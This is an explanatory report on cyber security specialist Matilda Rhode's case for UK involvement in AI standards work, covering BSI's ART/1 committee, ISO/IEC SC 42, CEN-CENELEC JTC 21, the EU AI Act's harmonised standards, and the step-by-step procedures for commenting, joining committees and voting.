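# Matilda Rhode on UK participation in international AI standards

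## Who Matilda Rhode is and which bodies write AI standards

Matilda Rhode is a cyber security specialist who was sector lead for AI and cyber security at the British Standards Institution (BSI), which represents the United Kingdom in international standards work. In that role, she explained AI standards to people outside the field and encouraged them to help write the standards. A standard is a voluntary document that sets out agreed good practice or requirements. A committee of experts writes it and a standards body publishes it. Governments have begun to rely on standards for the technical detail of their AI rules, so these little-known committees have more influence than people might expect.

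Rhode researched malware before she worked on standards. According to CyBOK's *Matilda Rhode*, a profile page of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (a free reference work for the profession), she took a first degree in social science and a PhD in malware detection. She was lead author of a study, run by Cardiff University with Airbus, on stopping malware that is already running. The system monitors a program's behaviour, such as which ports it opens and what it downloads, predicts within a second what the program will do next, and kills it if it predicts harmful behaviour. In tests on thousands of malware samples, it saved up to 92 per cent of files from corruption, the team reported in Cardiff University's *Scientists create new method to kill cyberattacks in less than a second* (2022). Rhode, by then Head of Innovation and Scouting at Airbus, added that its accuracy still had to improve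 before anyone could use it.

Rhode had moved to BSI by September 2023, when her slides *AI for Security Topic Guide* gave her title as sector lead. The slides present a guide to the uses of AI in cyber defence, which she worked on for CyBOK just as ChatGPT came out. CyBOK's *Accessible, authoritative and reliable* (2024), an interview from September 2024, gives her the same title. It also mentions that she had earlier managed an industry cyber innovation team and that she sat on CyBOK's executive board, where her task was to get industry to take up the project. She may have started at BSI before September 2023 and left after September 2024.

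By 2025 Rhode was working for the water company Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water. CyBOK lists her there as Security Vulnerability Manager, while Greenberg (2025) calls her head of security operations in *Turning AI Chaos into Cyber Clarity*, a report on a Cardiff security conference. Laura Bishop, a psychologist who studies human vulnerability to cyber-attacks, has taken over as BSI's sector lead, and the AI Standards Hub listed her in that role in July 2026.

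Rhode's public record on standards is small. It consists of one talk, one article, a five-minute introduction and some remarks in an interview:

- October 2023: a talk at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy.
- February 2024: a short article for the Foundation for Science and Technology, a British charity that brings scientists and policymakers together.
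- 2024: the opening slot of BSI's *AI assurance*, a webinar for small firms under BridgeAI, a programme of the government's innovation agency.
- September 2024: the CyBOK interview, in which standards come up only in passing.

Her other appearances add little. The 2023 slides end by listing two standards by number only, and the 2025 conference talk was about securing AI inside an organisation.

The IGF talk is the fullest statement of her views. Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* carries the transcript, with a notice that software generates the site's reporting and that its accuracy is not guaranteed. The transcript is plainly machine-made, since it spells her name "Road" and turns CEN-CENELEC, a pair of European standards bodies, into "CENTER-ELECT". IGF's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*, the organisers' own account,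 spells her name correctly and confirms the outline of what she covered, so the transcript is decent evidence of her argument but weaker evidence of her exact words. The organisers had originally listed a BSI colleague, Sahar Danesh, for BSI's part of the presentation, so some of what Rhode said is probably BSI's standard account of itself. The talk doesn't separate that account from her own opinions.

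### What a standard is

Rhode's *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation* (2024), the Foundation article, defines standards as "voluntary codes of best practice, usually written by experts". At the IGF, she expanded on this definition by comparing standards with two other kinds of rule.

Rhode distinguished standards from the law. Organisations have to comply with the regulation that regulators write, but they may ignore a standard, which comes from a committee of volunteers who know the subject. She added that standards bodies such as BSI publish standards but do not write them. By her figure, BSI publishes roughly 3,000 a year, each written by its own committee.

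The other was the code that a company writes for itself. She told the audience that the large AI developers had each drawn up slightly different internal rules of good practice. These codes give customers little help in comparing suppliers, and a company can change its own code alone. A standard gives everyone the same text, and changes to it have to go through a committee that includes other interests.

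The best-known examples, ISO 9001 on quality management and the ISO 27001 series on information security, are not about AI. Their counterpart for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. In October 2023, when it was in its last draft, Rhode called it the first international standard on AI. That was too broad, since ISO and IEC had already published one on AI terminology in 2022. BSI's *What is BS ISO/IEC 42001?* (2024) calls it, more narrowly, the first certifiable management system standard for AI. An outside auditor can check an organisation against a certifiable standard and issue a certificate.

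Rhode also told the IGF audience that committees work by "two-thirds consensus", a phrase that conflates consensus with voting. Consensus means general agreement, which a committee reaches by working through sustained objections until they are resolved. A fraction such as two-thirds applies to the vote that approves a draft. The difference matters to a small organisation because a well-reasoned objection can change a text even if the objector would lose a vote.

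A voluntary standard can still acquire legal weight. The European Union's AI Act sets out requirements for high-risk AI systems in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its way is good enough. Sundeep Bhandari of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, told the same IGF session that the Commission had asked for standards on ten issues. When Rhode wrote her article four months later, none had yet been tied to the Act.

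The UK government, by contrast, presents standards as a more flexible alternative to regulation in *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), its strategy for digital standards up to 2030, on the grounds that they are easier to update than legislation. It also says that standards can complement regulation. A standard that provides a way to comply with EU law may therefore also give the UK a reason to legislate less.

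### From ART/1 to the international and European committees

Early in her talk, Rhode asked whether anyone in the room had been involved in developing standards, and nobody had. She later showed a slide of acronyms and numbers as a quiz, and acknowledged that they make the field "quite impenetrable" at first. Most of them identify a committee and the organisation it belongs to.

The UK takes part in international AI standards work through ART/1, BSI's committee on artificial intelligence. ART/1 is a mirror committee, which follows the work of an international committee, comments on its drafts and decides how the country will vote. Its members form the UK position, which BSI presents internationally. In January 2024 ART/1's chair was Milan Patel, of Microsoft's corporate standards group. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality and compliance, was deputy chair of the UK's AI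 committee by the time of the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026*.

Two international organisations share responsibility for AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers a wide range of industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Information technology falls to both, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. Its Subcommittee 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42) writes the AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, so British experts take part in SC 42 through BSI and ART/1 rather than as individuals.

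The equivalent European bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, which have the same 34 national members. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, which Sebastian Hallensleben chaired in March 2026, writes the standards meant to support the AI Act. BSI belongs to CEN and CENELEC as well as to ISO and IEC. Neither European body is an EU institution, and BSI remained a member of both after the UK left the EU. A UK researcher can therefore help to draft the technical detail behind an EU law on which the UK had no vote, again through ART/1. techUK's *AI and data assurance and standards with the BSI*, an event notice from the technology trade association, refers to a forthcoming risk management framework "from ART 1 and the European AI committee".

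Some people also work at both levels. James Gealy, of the non-profit SaferAI, co-leads JTC 21's project on AI risk management and edits an ISO/IEC specification on benchmarking and red-teaming large language models. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.

Rhode described only part of this chain. In the talk she named ART/1, JTC 1 and its subcommittee 42, and explained how the international level maps to the national one. In the article she named ISO, IEC, CEN/CENELEC and two other bodies, but not JTC 21 or ART/1, so its readers learn that European standards will support the AI Act but not which committee to approach.

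Her article also covers two bodies that work differently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a US-centred organisation with participants from more than 160 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has over 900 members worldwide, with BSI as the UK's national member. ETSI has produced a standard on the cyber security of AI, EN 304 223. The UK government, which had already published a code of practice on the subject, helped substantially with the drafting. The AI Standards Hub has since reported that EN 304 223 has been formally adopted as a European standard. So ART/1 is the main British route into AI standards, but not the only one.

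### The AI Standards Hub

Rhode gave her IGF talk on behalf of the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that helps people get involved in AI standards but doesn't write or vote on them. The Hub began as an item in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. The UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* then announced a pilot led by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, with BSI and NPL. The three partners launched the Hub on 12 October 2022. The Turing does academic research, BSI has the committees and the seat at ISO, and NPL works on measurement. Rhode explained this combination by saying that much of what people want from AI standards, such as ways to trace training data or find a model's weaknesses, was still an open research problem.

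She described two missions for the AI Standards Hub. The first was to advance the responsible use of AI by drawing on the particular benefits of standards as a governance tool. The second was to equip people to participate actively in international AI standardisation, by helping to develop standards and by making informed use of published ones. The Hub promises special consideration for groups that standards committees have traditionally lacked, including civil society organisations and small firms.

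Its work falls into four areas, which Florian Ostmann, then the Turing's head of AI governance, went through straight after Rhode's part:

- The observatory is a pair of online databases, one of AI standards and one of AI policies from around the world. The standards database held more than 300 entries in October 2023, both published and in draft. A user can filter them, follow a draft and get a notice when it moves to its next stage, which is useful to anyone waiting for the moment to comment.
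- Community and collaboration covers workshops and online discussion, along with a standing forum in which UK regulators can talk among themselves.
- Knowledge and training offers e-learning and live courses on how standards come about and on what good AI practice looks like.
- Research and analysis looks for gaps, and for the standards that deserve attention first.

The Hub was still running in 2026. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of organisations that test and certify others, now appears among the bodies behind it. A UKAS manager helped the three founding partners open the Hub's second Global Summit, held in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March. By then Ostmann had left for the London School of Economics. NPL was setting up a separate Centre for AI Measurement, which will help companies and researchers develop tools for testing AI. The Department for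 Science, Innovation and Technology, which supports the Hub, held its first UK Digital Standards Summit directly after the Glasgow meeting. In its June strategy, the government named the Hub as one means of removing barriers to participation, but did not specify any funding for this.

Newcomers can rely more on the AI Standards Hub's website than on its live programme. In June 2026, the calendar in the Hub's *Events* listed no upcoming events. The databases and e-learning can be used without live events, and Bhandari told the IGF audience that people anywhere in the world were welcome to use them.

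## Why Rhode thinks taking part matters, and how far the evidence supports it

Rhode's case for joining a standards committee is spread across different sources. Her 2024 article mostly explains why governments rely on standards, and her IGF talk explains why companies follow them. Together they make a good argument that committees have influence, but they give much weaker support for the claim that any single member does.

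Rhode began with the difficulty of regulating AI. The term "AI" covers several technologies, and sometimes a larger system in which AI is only one component. A legislature can require such a system to be fair or robust, but it can't easily spell out what an engineer should do in each case. Several governments have therefore stated principles and pointed to standards for the detail.

Rhode also wrote that someone in Mexico might use a free language model, and within seconds the query could go to a data centre in Arizona and on to research teams in France. Each country's law stops at its border, but an international standard, agreed by national committees and then by an international one, gives everyone along that route a common reference.

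She also thought that standards bodies already bring together the right people, experts who understand how to build and deploy the technology. She said that "some" standards processes also include the public interest, and called wider participation a continuing goal. BSI, for example, has a Consumer and Public Interest Network whose members sit on its committees.

At the IGF, Rhode explained why a company would adopt a voluntary code. According to Digital Watch's transcript, she said that shared practice builds trust between a company and its customers, and in both directions along the supply chain. Following a standard can also open markets by satisfying trade requirements, and it can be a path towards regulation, as it is for medical devices.

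All this is a reason to take part because whoever writes the detail shapes the rule, though Rhode left that step mostly implicit. For example, Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system, and a committee then decides what an adequate one contains. Providers who want legal certainty will follow the committee's text, and few will do much beyond it.

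That inference depends on how heavily the law relies on standards and how many companies use them. Even if a committee has a great deal of power, a new member may have very little, and Rhode offered no evidence about what one extra participant changes.

### Her three examples in late 2026

Rhode named the UK, Brazil and the EU as places where regulation referred to standards. Only the EU example has become strong evidence for her argument.

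The UK government had set five principles for its existing regulators to apply in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Rhode counted 17 international standards in the accompanying guidance. But the principles had no statutory force, and the guidance left regulators free to use other means. The government's 2026 strategy for digital standards keeps this approach. A British committee member can therefore influence what UK regulators recommend, but the UK has no general AI law that makes following the committee's standards a way to comply.

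Rhode cited Brazil's Bill 21 of 2020 for its use of international standards, but it was still only a bill at the time. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate set it aside and passed a different AI bill, number 2338 of 2023. Bill 21 therefore shows only that some legislators liked the idea of relying on standards.

In the EU the link is legal, because a harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The committee writes the detail of the standard, but publication alone does not create the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the published standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only then does the presumption apply.

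One standard, EN 18286, has come through this process so far. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British version is mainly for providers of high-risk systems. A British company that sells such a system in the EU can use the standard to show that it meets Article 17.

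The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, and that they missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025, the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A month later the Commission was still pressing JTC 21 at its meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's account in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. When the last quarter of 2026 began, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

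The delay helped to change the law. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its opening recitals give the late standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators expected. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement.
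- 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027, for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The EU put off the AI Act's main requirements even though the law was in force, partly because committees of volunteers had not finished writing the standards. This delay is better evidence for Rhode's argument than anything she could cite in early 2024. The Omnibus also adds to the committees' work, because legislators want the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and an older safety law.

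The EU example has a large gap, however. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose AI models, which are the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. For these models the Commission points to a code of practice, which doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. Someone who joins the European work now will mostly deal with particular high-risk uses of AI, and much less with the most capable models.

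### Who follows a voluntary standard

Outside the EU's high-risk rules, companies can ignore AI standards, and many do. The best evidence comes from two Oxford researchers, Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025). They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people in rival organisations such as business consortia, and people who use standards in government and companies. They chose this range because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. Their case study was bias in large language models, and they don't claim that it represents every issue in advanced AI.

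The interviewees reported low adoption of international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception, as companies were beginning to use it. Companies can also use guidance and tests from industry groups, engineering consortia and government AI safety institutes, which serve a similar purpose. Several interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options.

Roberts and Ziosi's argument about buyers weakens Rhode's point about supply chains. In some industries, a dominant buyer can insist that its suppliers hold a certificate, and the whole market follows. They argue that this pressure is weaker for general-purpose AI because the customers are spread across every sector and few can dictate terms to the developer. A hospital or a bank can ask a small supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it has little power to demand one from the company that trained the underlying model.

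Her point about borders also needs qualifying. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, but allow broad exceptions. The EU has already departed from international standards in places. SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, but JTC 21 still wrote EN 18286 for the Act's quality management requirement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no presumption of conformity. JTC 21 does also adopt international standards, including SC 42's, according to CEN-CENELEC's *artificial intelligence*. An SC 42 text that British experts improve may therefore be adopted in Europe, but this isn't guaranteed.

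### Whether industry controls the committees

If committees have this much influence, companies have good reason to fill them. Some experts told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies place staff on several national committees at once. Each country has one vote at ISO and IEC, so a company that helps form five countries' positions can have far more influence than its single seat on any one committee suggests. One interviewee contrasted well-paid specialists who work on standards full time with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in".

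A civil society organisation took a similar complaint about the European standards work to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The organisation objected that the standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the AI standards and don't publish the minutes of their meetings, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

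The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration by the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness in how the standards bodies work, a process that outsiders find hard to inspect.

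Rhode would presumably reply that the public interest already has a place on committees. Some evidence from Europe supports this. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The trade unions also attended the Copenhagen meeting. This shows that these groups were present but not what they changed, which is hard to find out because the minutes are closed.

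The risk of capture can also be a reason to join, because a committee without consumer or civil society members will hear only from industry. Joining helps if the newcomers can put in enough time to be heard. Some civil society figures told Roberts and Ziosi that anything short of full participation, such as an invitation to comment on drafts, would not give them meaningful influence.

The companies with the most influence over standards aren't always the ones that build the most advanced models. Interviewees described OpenAI and several similar developers as largely absent from formal standards work. These companies have no tradition of taking part, and their products work well without a common standard. Their absence limits their influence over the text of the standards and deprives the committees of people who know the newest systems.

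### Questions of value

Standards committees developed to answer technical questions, such as how to measure a device and what counts as a safe reading. Fairness is a different kind of question. An expert in machine learning has no special authority to settle it, and the committee's members are not elected.

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave a good example of a difference between national laws that an international committee can't remove by choosing a number. Under the four-fifths rule in the United States, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If 50 per cent of male applicants get an interview, at least 40 per cent of female applicants should get one. The interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK, which has different equality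 law.

Committees have tried to avoid the problem by staying technical. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness. This approach lets people from different countries agree on a text, but it can miss unfair treatment, because a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat one of them unjustly.

It is reasonable for legislators to decide what counts as unlawful discrimination and for a standard to set out how to measure, record and report differences between groups. In the EU, the Commission's review lets a public authority reject a text that departs from the law. But the choice of what to measure favours some ideas of fairness over others, so the committee will always make some of the value judgements itself. Though Rhode didn't address this problem, it strengthens her case for including the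 public interest, because these are the decisions in which technical experts most need other people to take part.

### Whether standards can keep up

In the 2024 interview with CyBOK, Rhode answered the complaint that standards are too slow by arguing that society absorbs new technology slowly, which leaves time for "a more thoughtful approach". She added that people who write standards know how often written advice needs updating, and that old patterns keep coming back in cyber security despite marketing that stresses novelty.

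Rhode's forecasts from the previous year had mixed results. She told the IGF audience to expect ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 or January 2024, and it came out that December. This was a fairly safe prediction, because the text was already a final draft open only to editorial comments. She expected ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001, in the spring or summer of 2024, but ISO and IEC published it about a year later, in July 2025. For a year and a half, companies could seek a certificate under 42001 while the specific rules for its auditors were unfinished.

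Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards normally take 18 to 36 months. A developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. Rhode's answer works better for organisations that adopt AI than for companies that create it. A local council may well need years to bring a system into routine use, and advice on supervising it will probably last. But a method for finding dangerous behaviour in a new model could be out of date before the committee approves it.

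Some of the ways standards bodies speed up their work make participation harder. Under ISO and IEC fast-track procedures, a text gets less scrutiny and a company has a better chance of pushing through its own version. In Europe, the 2025 package included a request for JTC 21 to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active, which left little room for newcomers. Wider participation can also slow the work. Interviewees in the Oxford study said that new members, who often couldn't attend consistently, had reopened points on which the committee was close to agreement. Rhode wanted both wider participation and useful standards for a fast-moving technology, but she didn't discuss the tension between them.

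### Managing an organisation and testing a model

How much this matters for AI safety depends on the type of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 cover how an organisation is run. An auditor can check whether a company has assessed its risks, given someone responsibility for them and kept records. The company may pass and still release a model that helps a user do serious harm, because the auditor examines its procedures without testing the model. A test standard would specify how to test the model, such as which attacks to try and how to score the answers.

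Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards bodies should concentrate on the management side. They call this the "trailing edge", meaning problems people already understand well, and would leave the newest testing methods to faster organisations. They contrast AI with shipping containers, which can be built and tested from a standard that gives their dimensions and required strength. A standard for advanced AI can require a developer to evaluate its model, but someone else has to supply an up-to-date evaluation. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, already publishes safety benchmarks that could fill this role.

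They also considered whether newer organisations should replace the traditional bodies altogether, as happened with the internet, but decided against it because the incentives are different. Companies needed common internet standards for their networks to connect. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so a company has less to gain from writing a demanding one unless governments or customers press for it. ISO and IEC have the reputation and certification systems to help apply that pressure. This is a persuasive reason to keep them involved, although it rests on interviews and one case study, and the authors had no public data on who adopts which standards.

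SC 42's work already extends somewhat beyond management. In 2024 it published a technical report on functional safety, which concerns AI in equipment whose failure could injure people, and another document on measuring and treating unwanted bias. Neither was written to address the particular dangers of advanced language models. The committee has also been updating its 2022 terminology standard to cover advanced AI. Its closest work to testing advanced language models is the specification on benchmarking and red-teaming that James Gealy of SaferAI edits. That project will be a good test of the Oxford argument because it takes a formal committee into an area where methods change quickly. The specification is most likely to last if it describes how to design and report a test and leaves individual attacks to documents that others can update more often.

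For this to work, the people who develop the tests have to talk to the people who write the standards. MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees. Roberts and Ziosi thought the links with government AI safety institutes were weak, even though these institutes do some of the most relevant work on evaluating models. One of them is the UK's AI Security Institute, and a British evaluator who joined ART/1 could bring that knowledge directly into SC 42.

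## How to take part through BSI, step by step

The easiest way to influence an AI standard is to comment on a draft, which doesn't require joining anything. BSI's *How you can help create the standards that make society better* invites comments on draft standards and on proposals for new ones. BSI's online portal gives each project one of six statuses: proposal, drafting, public comment, comment resolution, approval and published standard. An outsider has to comment on a draft while its status is "public comment", and the AI Standards Hub's alerts can help them avoid missing that stage.

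The public will probably have less than 12 weeks to comment, because national bodies get 12 weeks to respond to an international or European draft at this stage and ART/1 needs part of that time to agree a UK position. A useful comment identifies the clause, explains what would go wrong in practice and offers replacement wording. But commenters can't defend their points when the committee discusses them, which is a good reason to join.

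### Applying to join ART/1

BSI's committees accept applications at any time, under the *Committee Recruitment Policy* of January 2021. Applicants fill in an online form, name the committee or standard they want to work on, and upload a CV. They need relevant knowledge or experience, but not a background in standards. BSI also encourages applications from people affected by a standard and from groups that have had little say in the past.

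People can apply as individuals or on behalf of an organisation. If they apply on behalf of an organisation, someone with authority there emails BSI's committee manager, who looks after the committee's membership and work programme, to confirm the nomination. The nominee still fills in the form, and nomination doesn't guarantee a seat. Unlike individual applicants, nominees have to consult their organisation and report back to it.

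BSI makes the final decision, sometimes after consulting existing members. The committee manager considers what the applicant knows and which interests the committee already represents. Under an older BSI policy, there must also be a suitable vacancy, and in many cases an individual may need an organisation's endorsement. BSI may therefore turn down a well-qualified person because ART/1 already has several people like them.

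*Formal AI Standardization*, by two BSI managers (Jones and Tan, 2023), reports that ART/1 had 118 experts in 2023 and that no category of member made up more than 24 per cent. Its chart appears to show academic and research institutions at 24 per cent, large companies at 18, small and medium-sized firms at 14 and non-profits at 4. If those shares are still roughly right, adding a charity would improve the balance more than adding another university. Applicants should say in the form what they would add to the committee.

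BSI tries to complete the process within four weeks. People who live outside the UK should apply to their own country's national standards body.

### What members have to do

Committee members are unpaid. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* estimates three or four meetings a year when a committee has active work, generally on weekdays between nine and five. Members can attend online. They do much of the remaining work by email and on BSI's document platform, to deadlines agreed in advance. Membership has no fixed term, and members can pause or leave at any time. BSI expects them not to miss three meetings in a row without sending apologies or contributing in some other way.

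Members must also declare conflicts of interest and respect the confidentiality of the process, so a campaign group can't publish a working draft to rally support, and a researcher may not be able to quote one in a paper. Contributors can generally keep using their own original material elsewhere, so a researcher who offers a committee a test method can still publish it. BSI provides introductory training and courses on European and international standards work.

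### Which role to choose

A committee member can take on further roles, and what they may say depends on the role.

| Role | Work | Whose view the person gives |
|---|---|---|
| Committee member | Helps ART/1 agree UK comments and votes | Their own, or that of the organisation they represent |
| Panel member | Helps to draft a particular text, after which BSI dissolves the panel | Their own expertise |
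| UK delegate | Attends a meeting of SC 42 or JTC 21 | ART/1's agreed view |
| UK expert | Works on a draft in an international or European working group | Their own expertise |

BSI appoints delegates one meeting at a time. A delegate has to present ART/1's position even if they argued against it within the committee. Experts in working groups have more freedom because they act in a personal capacity under the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for writing international standards. An expert who thinks a proposed bias test is unsound can say so even if ART/1 likes it. But the expert can't commit the UK's vote, and ART/1 could vote against a text that its own expert helped to write. The Directives recommend that experts stay in close contact with their national body, which makes this less likely.

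UK expert is usually the best role for a researcher, because working groups write the first drafts and specialist knowledge matters most there. A researcher can try it out first if the convenor, who leads the working group, invites them as a guest. Guests can attend up to two meetings before they have to join through a national body or a liaison organisation.

A small firm should normally start by commenting on the one draft that affects its product. If that draft is important enough, the firm can apply to join ART/1 and follow the draft there. Joining a working group makes sense only if someone at the firm already works on the problem, since ISO and IEC can remove inactive experts and bar them from that group for a year.

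A civil society group would do better to nominate a member of ART/1. The committee settles the UK's position on every draft, whereas an expert works on one text at a time. Groups with an international membership can also apply to SC 42 for liaison status, but a charity that operates only in the UK would not qualify. A "category A" liaison can attend committee meetings, appoint experts and propose new standards. A "category C" liaison takes part in a single working group. Neither type can vote, and both need the approval of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote on the application.

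### An SC 42 draft from proposal to publication

The current rules are in a single edition of the Directives, which ISO (2026) told its committees in May would apply from 5 October 2026. It replaces the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 had used. Suppose a country now proposes an SC 42 standard on how companies should report AI failures.

1. SC 42's participating members, the countries that have committed to work actively and vote, have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. The chair can shorten this to eight. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and at least five of the countries in favour must supply experts. ART/1 decides the UK's vote and whether to offer someone.
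2. A working group writes a working draft. UK experts contribute directly, but ART/1 has no vote at this point.
3. SC 42 circulates a committee draft for comment, usually for eight weeks and at most for 16. ART/1 sends in the UK's comments, and SC 42 has to respond to each one. This is a national committee's main chance to change the technical content, although the chair can skip the stage if the experts already agree.
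4. Every national body in ISO and IEC, including those that don't take part in SC 42, has 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. ART/1 decides the UK's vote and can attach comments. It can't vote yes on condition that SC 42 makes a change.
5. The national bodies then have six weeks to vote on a final draft. ART/1 can support or oppose it, or abstain, but it is too late for technical changes. If the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes, SC 42 goes straight to publication.
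6. ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks of approval.

The voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks at their standard lengths. A project must reach the final vote within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, or ISO and IEC cancel it automatically. A newcomer who wants to change what companies must report should therefore join before the committee draft comes out. The Directives also discourage countries from raising substantial points for the first time at a meeting, because the other delegations won't have had a chance to consult at home.

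Technical specifications go through fewer stages. They can contain requirements, but committees use them for subjects that are still developing, as many in AI are. The Directives require only a working draft and an eight-week vote. A committee draft is optional, and there is no enquiry stage. The document on benchmarking and red-teaming that James Gealy edits is a technical specification. Such documents may never have a public draft, so anyone who cares about one has a stronger reason to join.

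### Consensus and the vote

The Directives treat consensus and the two-thirds vote separately, whereas Rhode's "two-thirds consensus" merged them. Before SC 42 sends out an enquiry draft, its chair judges whether there is consensus. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but there must be no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee must have tried to take everyone's views into account.

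The chair has to try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but can move on if that fails. If only one participant keeps objecting, the chair may decide that this doesn't amount to sustained opposition, record the objection and carry on. A small organisation with a serious objection therefore needs allies, preferably in several countries.

A fallback rule may explain Rhode's wording. If the chair doubts whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the participating members may be enough to send it to the enquiry stage.

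The votes on the enquiry draft and the final draft are different, because there the arithmetic decides. A draft has to pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast may be against.

Abstentions don't count. Nor do votes against a draft that come without technical comments.

Suppose 30 countries vote, all of them participating members, with 21 in favour and 9 against. Support is 70 per cent, above the two-thirds required, but the draft still fails because opposition is 30 per cent, more than the quarter allowed.

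If two of the nine opponents gave no technical comments, their votes would be excluded and the draft would pass 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter against. So if ART/1 wants a UK vote against a draft to count, someone has to write down a technical reason, and a member can supply one. The Directives also encourage a country to abstain when it has no national consensus, so a member who can't persuade ART/1 to vote against a draft may still be able to stop it from voting in favour.

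### The European route

British experts can still work on European standards, but the UK's vote carries less weight on the standards that support the AI Act. Because of Brexit, BSI no longer met the membership requirements of CEN and CENELEC, according to *New CEN and CENELEC membership concept* by KAN, a German occupational safety body. The two organisations let BSI stay on until the end of 2021 while they changed their rules. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC General Assemblies agreed new governance arrangements* (June 2021) described the result as a category of full membership. BSI (2021) then confirmed that its membership would continue from 1 January 2022.

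BSI kept its right to run committees, propose new work and send experts, as well as its seats on the technical boards, according to *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC* (2022), a notice from the trade association BMTA. Its representation in the governing bodies changed. As a member, BSI still normally has to publish each European standard unchanged as a British one and withdraw any conflicting British standard. Once a European project starts, BSI generally can't publish a new national standard on the same subject, so a British company that dislikes the European draft can't get around it by asking BSI for a competing one.

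The voting rules are in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). A draft goes through a 12-week enquiry, which combines public comment with a vote, and then usually an eight-week formal vote. Larger countries have more weight. In CEN, a draft needs 55 per cent of the votes, from countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all those voting. The UK has 11.02 per cent of the members' total population, behind only Türkiye and Germany. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71 per cent of the weighted votes. The UK has 29 weighted votes, the joint highest number. The rules for a JTC 21 project depend on which of the two organisations leads it.

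Standards that the European Commission has requested, including those that give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, face a double count. CEN and CENELEC count the votes of all their members, and also count separately the votes of members in the European Economic Area (EEA), which covers the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that a 2022 EU regulation made this necessary. The EEA result prevails:

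- If the EEA members approve a draft, it passes even if the full membership rejects it.
- If the EEA members reject a draft that the full membership approves, the technical board discusses it. If the board can't agree, the EEA members decide.

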